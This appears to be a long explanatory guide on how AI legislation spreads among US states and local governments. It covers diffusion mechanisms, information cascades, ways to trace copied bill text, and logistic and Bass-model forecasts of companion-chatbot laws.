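# How AI rules spread between governments: when to copy a leader, when to wait and when to act first

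## What policy diffusion is and the four choices a government faces

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another government adopts it. Political scientists have studied it among the American states since the 1960s. It now matters to officials deciding what to do about artificial intelligence (AI), because much of the early AI law in the United States has come from state and local governments. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) describes the states as "regulators of first resort" in areas of technology where Congress has been slow to legislate.

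The decision tends to start the same way in a state, province, county, city or school system (all "subnational bodies"). Its members hear that another government, the leader, has passed a rule on something such as chatbots that talk to children or software that screens job applicants. Someone proposes a similar rule at home. The would-be follower can then copy the leader's rule, adapt it, wait, or act on its own.

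Copying means enacting the leader's rule with the same definitions, duties, coverage and penalties, and changing only what the local legal code requires, such as section numbers and the name of the enforcing agency.

Adapting means starting from the leader's text and changing who the rule covers, what they must do, or what happens if they don't. Illinois legislators did this in 2026 with a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California and New York had passed laws in 2025 that require developers of such models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that Illinois added a yearly audit by an outside party. Connecticut took only one provision, the protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

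Waiting means deciding not to enact a rule now and stating what would end the wait, such as a date, a court ruling or the leader's first enforcement figures. A government that sets no such condition is inactive, though waiting and inactivity look alike from outside.

Acting first means a government writes its own rule, either because no other government has adopted one or because the existing rules don't fit. Colorado did this in May 2024 with a law that placed a duty of care on those who develop or use "high-risk" AI systems, meaning systems that materially affect people's access to things like jobs, loans, housing and insurance.

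A government can mix these choices, even within one bill. Connecticut copied one clause of the frontier laws and left out the rest, which it may have been waiting on or refusing.

### When similar laws are diffusion and when they are not

Academics usually say that policy diffusion occurs when one jurisdiction's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices" in others. *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (Gilardi, 2016) takes this definition from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett. It requires influence, but the policy itself doesn't have to spread. Diffusion therefore includes a leader's troubles persuading its neighbours to drop their own bills, but not thirty states adopting the same rule independently.

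That second possibility is a serious one for AI, because the same products reached every state at about the same time. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, counts 144 AI-related laws that states enacted in 2025. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. The later states may have read the earlier states' statutes and liked them. Or each may have had a scandal in its own high schools and would have passed a ban even if no other state had. To tell whether a leader influenced a follower, we need to know whether the follower would have done the same thing at the same time if the leader had done nothing, and a list of adoption dates can't show that.

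It can be hard to tell whether governments copied each other or responded separately to the same problem. In spring 2020, California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order against the coronavirus, and by 2 April, 38 states "had imitated the actions of those first adopters", Shipan and Volden write in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*. Governors were no doubt watching each other, but the virus also gave them all the same reason to act in the same fortnight, so the dates alone fit both explanations.

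Borrowed wording is better evidence of influence. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, found bills in Georgia, Illinois, Iowa and Maryland that closely followed Colorado's law. Colorado's influence on these bills is hard to doubt, but none had become law by that summer. Three had died in committee, and the Illinois bill was still in committee.

### Four ways one government influences another

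*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four mechanisms (learning, imitation, competition and coercion) and looks for each in the spread of antismoking laws across the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. It finds evidence for all four. It also notes that a phrase like "the city learned" is shorthand, since the people who learn or imitate are mayors, managers, council members and officials.

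Learning means adopting a rule because its results elsewhere suggest that it works. The nearest AI example is Colorado, where legislators elsewhere may well have learned what to avoid. In 2025 no other state passed a law on high-risk systems as broad as Colorado's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), and in 2026 Colorado's own legislators cut the law back considerably. But the law was not due to take effect until 2026, so in 2025 nobody could have known whether it reduced discrimination in hiring or lending. Legislators could see the political fight over it. Gilardi counts that as learning, since policymakers can study whether a policy meets its goals, how hard it is to implement, or whether it keeps its political support, though only the first shows whether the rule works.

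Imitation means adopting a rule because a respected or similar government has it, whatever its results. Shipan and Volden compare it to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did, whereas a learner sees someone touch a hot burner and keeps clear of it. Karch writes in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) that state officials may likewise copy a state they think resembles their own, regardless of whether its policy succeeded. The spread of laws on companion chatbots, AI programs that people talk to as friends or partners, looks at least partly like imitation. California and New York passed the first two in 2025. By July 2026 legislators had enacted 14 more, and Brennen finds that most of them build on the first two. That left very little time to measure how the first two had affected users. Still, worry about children and chatbots was strong everywhere, so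 some of the 14 might have passed without the first two.

Competition means adopting or avoiding a rule in order not to lose business or residents to another jurisdiction. Tax breaks for data centres, which house the computers that run AI, are a good example. For about fifteen years, Brennen writes, state legislation on data centres did little besides grant these breaks, and a state that refused had reason to fear losing the building to a neighbour. Gilardi reports that the evidence is overwhelmingly against the prediction of simple theories that such rivalry uniformly drags jurisdictions down to the laxest standard. Standards can also rise, as in the well-known "California effect", in which a state with a very large market sets a strict standard and others raise theirs to match.

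Coercion means adopting or dropping a rule under pressure from a higher or stronger government. In December 2025, President Trump directed the Department of Commerce to explore withholding federal broadband money from states that enact "onerous" AI laws. A governor who vetoes a bill for fear of losing that money has not judged the bill on its merits.

It helps to distinguish the four mechanisms because only learning carries information about whether a rule works. Suppose one state passes a chatbot law and nine others copy it because the first is large and admired. The next legislature sees ten laws, but until somebody measures the results in at least one of those states, it knows no more about whether children are safer than if only one state had acted. Competition and coercion can still give a government good reasons to act, such as a rival's tax offer or a threat to withhold a grant, but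 those reasons aren't evidence that the rule works.

Researchers have trouble telling the mechanisms apart. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed more than a hundred diffusion studies and found the same indicators used to measure different mechanisms. Geographic closeness, for instance, served as a measure of learning in ten cases, imitation in eleven and competition in three. So the common finding that states follow their neighbours does little to explain why they do.

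### Where the research comes from

Research on policy diffusion goes back to Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969), which scored each state by how early it tended to adopt new programmes compared with the others. Walker pictured the result as a tree, with a few regional leaders at the centre that copied and competed with each other, and the remaining states branching off behind the leader of their region. The index measures only how early states adopt programmes. The Pew Charitable Trusts noted in *Which States Are Most Innovative* (2012) that critics object to crediting a state for speed regardless of whether the policy had any merit.

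Gray (1973) studied state laws on education, welfare and civil rights and showed that the number of states adopting a law typically rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, in an S-shaped curve. She also argued that innovativeness is not a lasting trait, because a state could adopt early on one issue, or in one decade, and late on another. If that is right, California's record on car emissions is weak evidence about the quality of its chatbot law.

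Walker and Gray did not settle how to weigh a state's own circumstances against the influence of its neighbours. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry answered that question in 1990 with a study of state lotteries. For each state without a lottery, they estimated the chance that it would adopt one in a given year, based on conditions inside the state, such as its finances and the nearness of an election, and the number of neighbouring states that already had one. Their method, event history analysis, became the standard. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) pointed out that, as a result, most studies now follow one policy at a time and miss how the state behaves across policies. They returned to Walker's approach and recalculated his scores using more than 180 policies.

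Most of this research is about the United States, and mostly about its states. Shipan and Volden described their 2008 paper as the first large quantitative study of city policies across many states. Scholars of other countries have worked largely separately from those who study America, although Gilardi finds the two groups' concepts and results strikingly similar. The state findings come from fifty legislatures that have broad powers and share a language, a national press and a constitution. Where a national ministry sets policy and provinces carry it out, coercion probably explains more of the pattern and learning between equals explains less. The definitions should still apply in such places, but estimates of how fast policies spread, or how much a neighbour matters, may not.

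### What each level of government can do

American states have general power to make law within the limits of the federal Constitution and federal statutes, and they have used it to regulate AI in many ways. Kohler reports that at least nineteen states have adopted broad consumer privacy laws since 2018, and that most of those laws regulate automated decisions or profiling. In 2024 California and Florida required disclosures in certain political advertisements made with AI, and Utah required chatbots to disclose, when a user asks, that they are not human.

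Cities have weaker legal authority. Shipan and Volden call them "creatures of the state". The Constitution gives them no sovereignty, and they hold the powers that their state grants. Some states grant broad self-government, and others grant a short list of powers. In practice a city's surest tools are the ones it already uses for other purposes, such as land-use rules and control over what its own departments buy and how they use it. According to Brennen, dozens of cities have temporarily paused data-centre building and a handful have banned it. School districts also draw their authority from state law. That authority generally covers their own classrooms, staff, devices and contracts, so a district can decide what software its pupils use but not how a company must design it.

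Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's rule. A state can preempt its cities, and Congress can preempt the states, as some Republican senators tried to do for AI in 2025 with a moratorium that the Senate rejected. In the antismoking case, tobacco companies pursued state preemption as an explicit strategy against strict local ordinances. A preempted city can still pass a weaker law in case the state changes its mind, or pass a law to provoke a court challenge, but few do because there is so little to gain.

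Local governments can also influence states. In earlier work on the same antismoking laws, Shipan and Volden found that local adoptions could either relieve a state legislature of the need to act or push it to pass a statewide law to resolve the differences between local rules. Local adoptions tended to make a state law less likely where legislatures had few resources, and more likely where they were more professional, meaning better paid and staffed and longer in session. A city that regulates AI first may therefore provide a model for its state's law.

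### How much the states have legislated

States introduced 634 AI-related bills in 2024 and enacted 99 laws, by MultiState's count. In 2025 they introduced 1,208 bills and enacted 144 laws. By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 bills, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the same tracker. In the latest full tally of enacted laws, Brennen, of the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, counts 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. The full-year total will be higher, because California had enacted none by July. Jones (2026) reports in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that California has since passed several, on chatbots and digital replicas.

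Brennen suggests that federal pressure may explain why fewer states legislated, but the legislative calendar explains some of the drop. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* notes that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. That could account for up to four of the ten missing states.

Other organisations give quite different numbers for the same year. The Transparency Coalition (2025), for example, counted about half as many laws as MultiState.

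| Count for 2025 | Bills | Laws | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen | not given | 159 | end of year |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | end of year |
| Transparency Coalition | nearly 600 | 73 | late October |
| Dawson and colleagues | 260 | 22 | 27 June |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 | 2025 sessions |

The gap is partly due to timing but mostly due to definitions. Dawson and colleagues stopped counting in June, while MultiState updated its November figures with a handful of laws that states enacted at the end of the year. MultiState also includes study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum counts only bills likely to create direct compliance duties for private companies that develop or use AI, and its 20 includes bills that had passed the legislature but still awaited signature. Of MultiState's 144 laws, 27 contained no mandate.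 Only 28 placed specific mandates on private developers or deployers, a figure much closer to the Forum's 20.

For a legislature considering a particular bill, the useful number is how many governments have adopted that rule, which varies widely. Sixteen companion-chatbot or similar laws had been enacted by July 2026. Three states have frontier-model laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Colorado is the only state to have enacted broad duties for high-risk systems.

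## Finding out whether earlier adoptions carry information

When ten governments adopt the same rule, each may have judged it independently, or nine may have copied the first. Simple arithmetic shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose a state starts out thinking that a rule is as likely to be good as bad, and that any government that studies the rule for itself, through hearings or staff research, reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. A favourable verdict is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely if the rule is good as if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each independent favourable verdict multiplies the odds that the rule is good by 2.33. One verdict moves the odds from even to 2.33 to 1, a probability of 0.70. Three move them to about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.93. But if two of the three governments copied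 the other one, the three adoptions reflect only one verdict, and the probability stays at 0.70.

| Independent favourable verdicts | Probability the rule is good, if verdicts are right 60% of the time | Same, if right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.98 | over 0.999 |

The 70% is only an illustration, and it may be too high for a technology this new. Whatever the true figure is, adoptions that purely copy earlier ones add no information.

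Unfavourable verdicts count too. A government that studied the rule and turned it down cancels out one that studied it and adopted it. This is easy to forget, because a list of enacted laws leaves out the governments that said no. The three close copies of Colorado's law that died in committee, for example, would not be on it. (Not every dead bill is a verdict against the rule, of course. Sometimes the session just ends.)

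### How sensible governments end up copying each other

Ten adoptions can contain very little information even when every government reasons correctly. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) showed how this can happen. An information cascade starts when a decision-maker does best by following those who went before, whatever its own information suggests.

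Here is the simplest version, from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, with the same numbers as above. Three imaginary counties, Ash, Birch and Cedar, decide in that order whether to adopt a rule. Each county's staff privately reach a verdict that is right 70% of the time. Each county sees what the earlier counties did, but not what their staff concluded.

Ash has nobody to watch, so it follows its own verdict. If Ash adopts, Birch can infer that Ash's verdict was favourable. Birch then adopts too if its own verdict is favourable. If its own verdict is unfavourable, the two verdicts cancel out, the odds are back to even, and in the model Birch tosses a coin.

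If Birch also adopts, Cedar knows that Ash's verdict was favourable and that Birch's probably was, though Birch might have tossed a coin. From this, Cedar calculates a probability of 0.75 that the rule is good. If Cedar's own staff then conclude that the rule is bad, the probability falls to about 0.57, which is still more than half, so Cedar adopts anyway. It would also have adopted if its staff had liked the rule, so other counties can't learn from its adoption what its staff found. The next county is therefore in the same position as Cedar, and the probability stays at 0.75 even if a hundred more counties adopt.

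Cascades of either adoptions or rejections start quickly in this model. With 70% accuracy, there is a 79% chance that one has begun after two decisions. After ten decisions, the chance that none has begun is about 4 in 10,000.

Cascades are also often wrong. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives the probability that a cascade settles on the right answer as p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], where p is the accuracy of a single verdict. At 70% accuracy this is about 75%, so about one cascade in four ends with everybody doing the wrong thing. A county that ignored the others and trusted its own staff would be right 70% of the time, so watching the others adds only about five percentage points. If eleven counties had instead published their verdicts and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 92% of the time.

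Banerjee gives an extreme example with two restaurants. A hundred people each choose between restaurant A and restaurant B, and everyone knows beforehand that A is slightly more likely to be the better one (51% to 49%). Each person also has a private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip cancels the first, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A too. Everyone behind her does the same, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have gone to B, and so would everybody after that. Banerjee calls this harm to the people behind her the "herd externality". Cedar harms later counties in the same way when it copies, because they don't find out what its staff thought, even though copying was sensible for its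 own residents.

A respected leader makes the cascade less reliable. If Ash's information is even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, Birch no longer tosses a coin when its own verdict differs from Ash's. Birch and all the later counties defer to Ash, so the whole list of adoptions reflects a single verdict. If that verdict is right 71% of the time, so is the cascade, compared with 75% when the counties were equally well informed. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy in their review: according to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from deferring. A county can't choose its place in the queue, but it can ask its staff to write down their own view before they read California's bill.

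Cascades are easy to break because so little information supports them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch show that one piece of public evidence, even if it is a bit less accurate than a single county's verdict, can be enough to make the next county use its own judgment again. They also model a run of 1,000 decisions in which each private verdict is right 75% of the time. The last decision-makers are in the right cascade 81% of the time with no public evidence, and 98% of the time with an average of ten public findings over the whole run. A published evaluation of an AI rule can therefore be more useful than any number of further adoptions of the rule.

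A possible real-life case is a New Mexico village where 84 growers started planting a new hybrid corn in the 1940s. It yielded three times as much as the old seed, and within two years 60% of the growers had adopted it. Two years after that, only 3% were still growing it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

The model simplifies how governments behave. Its counties can only adopt or reject a rule, and they never talk to each other. Real governments can change a rule as they borrow it, and a county that takes the leader's text but halves the penalties reveals something about its own view. The model also leaves out the benefits of having the same rule as one's neighbours, such as lower costs for companies that operate in several states. Those benefits may be a good reason to copy, but they make adoptions even less informative about whether the rule works.

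The least realistic part of the example is that the counties don't talk to each other, and this is also the easiest part to change. Hearings and staff reports are often public, and a government can call the officials involved. When decision-makers can see each other's verdicts as well as actions, information keeps accumulating and they eventually settle on the right choice. So a government considering following others should try to find out what they knew and whether each learned it independently.

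### Who relied on whom in AI guidance for schools

State guidance on AI in schools is a good place to look because much of it lists its sources. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) analyses the documents issued by education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico. The 36 documents total 1,539 pages, including 408 from Illinois and two from Hawaii. They are advice rather than law, though schools may treat such advice as binding in practice.

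The researchers traced 5,351 references to 328 distinct sources. They reasoned that if states were experimenting and learning from each other, the documents should cite many different states. They found 61 citations of one state by another, in 21 of the 36 documents. In 53 of these cases, the document only pointed to the other state's work in a footnote, a reference list or a list of resources. In the remaining eight, the citing state acknowledged adopting something specific. For example, North Carolina and Ohio built on Washington's "Human–AI–Human" model, in which a person begins and ends any work done with AI, and North Dakota built on North Carolina's plan for introducing AI.

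Most of the citations were to a few early documents, especially those of Oregon (August 2023), North Carolina and Washington (both January 2024). Early documents have had more time to be cited, and Memon and colleagues did not adjust for that. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because California published its guidance in September 2023 and only four states cite it. Memon helped to write the Washington guidance that the study finds influential, but anyone can check the citations in the public documents.

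The 36 documents mention outside organisations much more often than any state. Of these documents, 28 cite TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative whose toolkit includes ready-made wording for others to use. Wyoming's guidance uses TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. A passage shared by all three comes from TeachAI, though a reader might think that three education departments had separately reached the same conclusion.

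Two other nonprofits, Code.org and Digital Promise, appear in 16 documents each. Code.org helped to launch TeachAI, and all three organisations co-wrote the TeachAI toolkit, so a department that cites all three may have one source rather than three independent ones. Readers would not learn this from the acknowledgements. Of the 22 documents that credit their contributors, 21 cite a nonprofit, but only seven name one as a contributor.

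The study counts a source as cited if a document mentions it even once, so the 28 departments that cite TeachAI did not necessarily copy it. Two-thirds of the 328 sources appear in only one document, so the departments also did a lot of separate reading. Twenty-nine documents cite the federal law on the privacy of student records, and 27 cite the federal law on children's privacy online. Departments would have cited these laws even if they had never heard of each other. The laws probably also help explain why 35 of the 36 documents discuss data privacy.

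States in the same census region also shared no more sources than states in different regions. On average, two states shared about one in eight of the sources that either cited. When the researchers shuffled the region labels 2,000 times, about three-quarters of the shuffles produced at least as much regional clustering as the real labels. Neighbouring departments may still have talked to each other or borrowed wording, since the test covers only the sources they cite. But a legislature or school system that looks for copying only among neighbours could easily miss a national organisation that supplied sources to all of them.

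### What shared wording can and can't reveal

Citations show only the borrowing that people admit to. Researchers can find more by comparing the texts themselves, and there are several ways to do this.

The simplest method is to look for shared sequences of words. A computer takes the first ten words of a document, then words two to eleven, then three to twelve, and so on, and checks which of these phrases also appear in another document. Two authors will rarely write the same ten words in a row by chance, except in stock legal phrases. But the method can easily miss copied text that has been edited. If a drafter changes "student" to "pupil", every ten-word phrase containing that word stops matching.

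Sentence embeddings deal with this problem. A language model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The researcher compares two lists using a score called cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Memon and colleagues treated a score of 0.80 as a close paraphrase, 0.90 as a near-duplicate and 0.98 as practically verbatim.

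Using both methods, they found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases across the school documents and 88 shared sentences that scored at least 0.98. The first number makes the copying look more extensive than it is, because the phrases overlap and a single copied passage of 100 words produces 91 of them.

Another approach counts the insertions and deletions needed to turn one sentence into another. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, used it to look for model bills, which are templates that organisations write for legislators. The project compared three templates with 1,804 AI bills introduced in state legislatures and Congress between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. One template came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Another reportedly came from Workday,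 a large human resources company. The third came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation of conservative state legislators and businesses. A bill counted as highly similar if it matched at least ten of a template's sentences with a score of 80% or more.

Twelve bills matched the Lawyers' Committee's template, nine matched Workday's and four matched ALEC's. That is at most 25 of 1,804 bills, or 1.4%, which seems low if one expects lobbyists to write most AI laws. However, the search covered only three templates. For the 245 longest bills, the researchers kept only the passages around AI-related keywords, so they could have missed copied text elsewhere in those bills. The data also stop before the 2026 wave of companion-chatbot laws.

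*Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (Kim, 2025) compared the text of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025, and also found less copying between states than one might expect. Much of the similarity came from legislators reintroducing their own state's bill in a later session, or filing near-identical bills in the same session to signal support. States came to use similar rhetoric, but they reused only a limited amount of text from other states' earlier sessions. Someone who finds several very similar AI bills should therefore first check whether most of them are one state's bill, reintroduced in different sessions.

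A more basic problem with text comparison is that a match doesn't show who copied whom. Some bills from 2023 resemble the Workday template, which became public only in March 2024. Pham and colleagues point out that legislators may have received the template privately before then, or that whoever wrote the template may have borrowed from the bills. Two matching bills may also share an older source that isn't in the database.

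The cut-offs also affect which bills are counted. Reporters at *The Record* had earlier found six state bills similar to Workday's template. The ACLU and Brown team's method missed one, a Connecticut bill that fell below the threshold, and picked up an Oklahoma bill that was not on the reporters' list. High scores can also hide important differences, because adding "not" to a long sentence reverses the rule but leaves the score well above 80%. A legislature that reads Colorado's law carefully and puts the idea in its own words may not register at all, and one that reads it and decides to do nothing will not register either.

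Finally, a government that copies a rule may still have exercised judgment. Wyoming's education department might have compared several templates and chosen TeachAI's because it was the best. An organisation that specialises in a subject may well write a better rule than a part-time legislature would. But then the evidence behind the rule is the organisation's, and it should be counted once, however many governments use the template. The organisation's interests also matter, because a company that sells hiring software and a civil rights group can both know a great deal about that software and will still draft different bills.

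### Evidence that governments sometimes do learn

The best-known evidence that governments do look at results comes from the Children's Health Insurance Program, a federal programme that let states try different ways to insure poor children. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied the changes states made to their programmes between 1998 and 2001. The study used pairs of states, whereas event history analysis usually follows single states. With pairs, a researcher can ask whether one state moved towards another's policy, and whether it was more likely to do so if that policy was succeeding. Gilardi and Füglister (2008) explain this approach in detail in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*.

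Volden found strong evidence that states were more likely to copy successful health insurance programmes than failing ones. Success mattered especially for changes that lowered a programme's cost and for changes made by legislatures rather than administrative agencies. If the same holds for AI, that may help explain why the school guidance, which comes from agencies, shows so few signs of states building on each other's experience. But health insurance was unusually easy to learn about, because states were running versions of one programme with the same aim and officials could compare them. AI rules are harder to compare because states with different rules often disagree about what the rules are for.

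In studies like this one, coincidence can look like learning. Pereira (2022) notes in *How Do Public Officials Learn about Policy?* that governments run by the same party tend to face similar problems, because similar voters elected them, so they may try the same solution without looking at what the others did.

An experiment avoids this difficulty because the researcher controls what officials see. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017) put two experiments into national surveys of American municipal officials. The officials read short descriptions of other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures, then said whether they wanted to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were relatively unwilling to learn more about it. The description could overcome this bias by stressing that the policy had succeeded, or that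 officials of the reader's own party had adopted it elsewhere.

Butler and colleagues measured interest in learning about zoning policies, not adoption of them, and their findings may not carry over to AI. Still, their results suggest two mistakes a legislature can make when it looks at a list of adopters. It may ignore good evidence because it comes from a state governed by the other party. It may also pay attention to a rule because its own party favors it elsewhere, which is not evidence that the rule works. If the same party governs all ten adopters, their decisions may also be less independent than they look, even if none copied another's text.

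### How to check a list of adopters

A legislature's staff can do a useful version of this check in a few days. It has three parts.

An analyst can trace where a rule's text came from by using a word processor's comparison function to compare each adopter's rule with the leader's, and then with any templates from companies, nonprofits and associations that work on the subject. The definitions are a good place to start, since they determine much of what a rule covers. For each match, the analyst can look up which text came first and who testified for the bill or helped draft it. The analyst can also record what the adopter changed, because a change is a sign that somebody thought about the rule.

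The first step is to count the independent sources. Adopters that took the same text count as one source for now, as do organisations that wrote their material together. The next step is to look for governments that considered the rule and rejected it on its merits. In a hypothetical case, ten states have a rule. The leader wrote it after its own hearings, six states used the leader's text, two used a nonprofit's template, and one commissioned its own study. That makes three verdicts, from the leader, the nonprofit and the state with the study. If each verdict has a 70% chance of being right, the probability that the rule is good is 0.93. If another state held hearings and rejected the rule, the probability falls to 0.84. If it then turns out that the nonprofit helped write the leader's bill, their two verdicts count as one. That leaves two verdicts for the rule and one against, and the probability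 falls to 0.70.

Ask each adopter what evidence it had. This step can change the count in either direction, because a state that copied the text may have tested the rule carefully, and one that wrote its own may have relied on a newspaper story. The person to ask is the sponsor's aide or the official who drafted the rule, and the questions can be quite blunt:

- Apart from the fact that other governments had adopted it, what made you think this rule would work?
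- Who argued against it, and what did they say?
- What did you change from the text you started with, and why?
- What have you found out since it took effect?

People defend decisions they have already made, so it helps to ask for the memo or the data rather than an opinion. It also helps to ask what kind of success they mean, since an aide who says that a bill "went really well" may be describing its easy passage and the senator's publicity rather than the law's effects. An adopter that copied every word of its law still counts as a separate verdict if it can produce its own evidence, but it adds nothing if it can point only to the leader. If none of the ten can produce any evidence, the legislature, like Ash County, has only its own staff's verdict to go on.

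## Forecasting how far and how fast a rule will spread

More states can adopt a rule while a legislature's staff are still checking which ones have, so it helps to estimate how many will have adopted it in a year or two. If forty states will soon have the rule, a legislature has little time to study the leader before most other states have decided, and companies will probably design their products around the rule whatever one small state does. If the rule will stop at a dozen states, a state that stays out will be in the majority.

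Researchers use three models to make such forecasts. Two of them also describe how diseases and new products spread, and the third estimates each state's chance of adopting the rule. Companion-chatbot laws are a good example for all three because they have spread quickly and nobody knows how much further they will go.

### Counting the chatbot laws

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by 1 September 2026, so ten had joined New York and California since the start of the year. Brennen's count of 16 by July also includes "similar laws". *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covers chatbots of all kinds and adds Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, for a total of 15 states.

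These trackers are easy to misread. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reported in June that 12 states had enacted such laws "in 2026", but it lists only 11, including New York and California, whose laws date from 2025. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) gives the same 11 states as the total. Adding MultiState's 12 to the two laws from 2025 would give 14, three too many for that date. The forecasts below use 12 as the total for the end of 2026, with 16 as the alternative. A few late laws could still raise either number, though most legislatures had finished by July.

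### The logistic curve

The logistic curve treats a rule as something that governments catch from each other. Suppose N states have the rule, K states will eventually have it, and r is a growth rate. The number of new adoptions per year is then:

r × N × (1 − N/K)

When few states have the rule, there is hardly anyone to catch it from. When nearly all the eventual adopters have it, hardly anyone is left to catch it. The rule therefore spreads fastest when half of the eventual adopters have it, and the running total follows the S-shape that Gray found in 1973. If N₀ states have the rule at the start, the total after t years is:

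N(t) = K / [1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × e^(−rt)]

An easier way to do this by hand is to divide the number of states that have the rule by the number that will adopt it but haven't yet. On a logistic curve, this ratio grows by the same factor every year.

Suppose all 50 states will eventually pass a chatbot law. At the end of 2025, two states had one and 48 didn't, a ratio of 0.042. A year later the numbers were 12 and 38, a ratio of 0.316, which is 7.6 times as high. If the ratio grows by the same factor again, it will reach 2.39 at the end of 2027, which means about 35 states with a law and 15 without.

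If only 25 states will ever pass such a rule, the ratio of states that have passed one to states that still will rose from 2/23 to 12/13, a 10.6-fold increase. Another increase of that size would bring the total to about 23 states at the end of 2027, and the spread would then be nearly over.

So the forecast is 35 or 23, depending on the ceiling K, and both curves fit the past counts perfectly. Two yearly counts can't determine three unknowns (the starting point, the growth rate and the ceiling), so any ceiling above 12 will fit. A few more early counts wouldn't help much, because while N is small compared with K, 1 − N/K is close to 1 and yearly adoptions are roughly r × N whatever K is. The ceiling only starts to affect the counts noticeably when growth slows, and by then about half of the eventual adopters have already decided.

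Even with a long record of adoptions, it can be unclear how many governments will eventually adopt a rule. In *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Boushey (2012) used adoptions from 1981 to 2000 to estimate that 37 states would eventually ban smoking in restaurants. The standard error was 12, so the usual 95% range runs from about 13 to 62 states, although there are only 50. Academics who study diffusion have the same difficulty because, as Mallinson and Jansa (2025) note in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, many studies are snapshots of a policy that is still spreading.

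Better clues about the ceiling come from outside the adoption counts. Gluck and Fryc were tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026. That makes 34 a more sensible guess for the next few years than 50, although many bills fail and a state with no bill this year may have one next year. With that ceiling, the logistic forecast for the end of 2027 is 28 states.

### The Bass model

The logistic curve leaves out anything that reaches all the states at once, such as a scandal on the national news or an offer of federal money. The Bass model, which dates from 1969 and is popular in marketing, includes it. New adoptions per year are:

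(a + b × N/K) × (K − N)

Here K − N is the number of eventual adopters that don't have the rule yet. They are all under a constant outside influence, a, and an influence from the states that already have the rule, b × N/K, which grows as more states adopt. If a is zero, this is the logistic curve, with b in place of r. If b is zero, adoptions are most frequent at the beginning and then become less frequent.

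Boushey fitted this model to 81 state policies. The last column of the table, calculated from those estimates, gives the time a policy would take to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual adopters.

| Policy | Outside influence (a) | Influence of adopters (b) | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber Alerts for abducted children | 0.00 | 3.01 | 1.5 |
| Motorcycle helmet laws | 0.31 | 0.96 | 2.6 |
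| Child welfare (average of 8) | 0.03 | 1.28 | 3.2 |
| All 81 policies (average) | 0.02 | 1.03 | 4.0 |
| Charter schools | 0.02 | 0.63 | 6.5 |
| Professional licensing (average of 5) | 0.01 | 0.27 | 15 |
| Restaurant smoking bans | 0.01 | 0.19 | 19 |

Helmet laws have a very high a, the measure of outside influence, because the federal government tied highway money to them. Amber Alerts spread even faster, but with no measurable outside influence. The logistic forecasts for chatbot laws imply a growth rate of about 2.0 to 2.4, which is higher than the average child-welfare policy's and lower than that of Amber Alerts.

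The logistic curve assumes that states adopted chatbot laws only because other states had. Suppose instead that each state reacted separately to the same news. Ten of the 48 states without a law adopted one in 2026, or 21%. If 21% of the remaining 38 do so in 2027, that adds eight, for a total of 20. The logistic curve gave a total of 35 with the same counts and the same ceiling.

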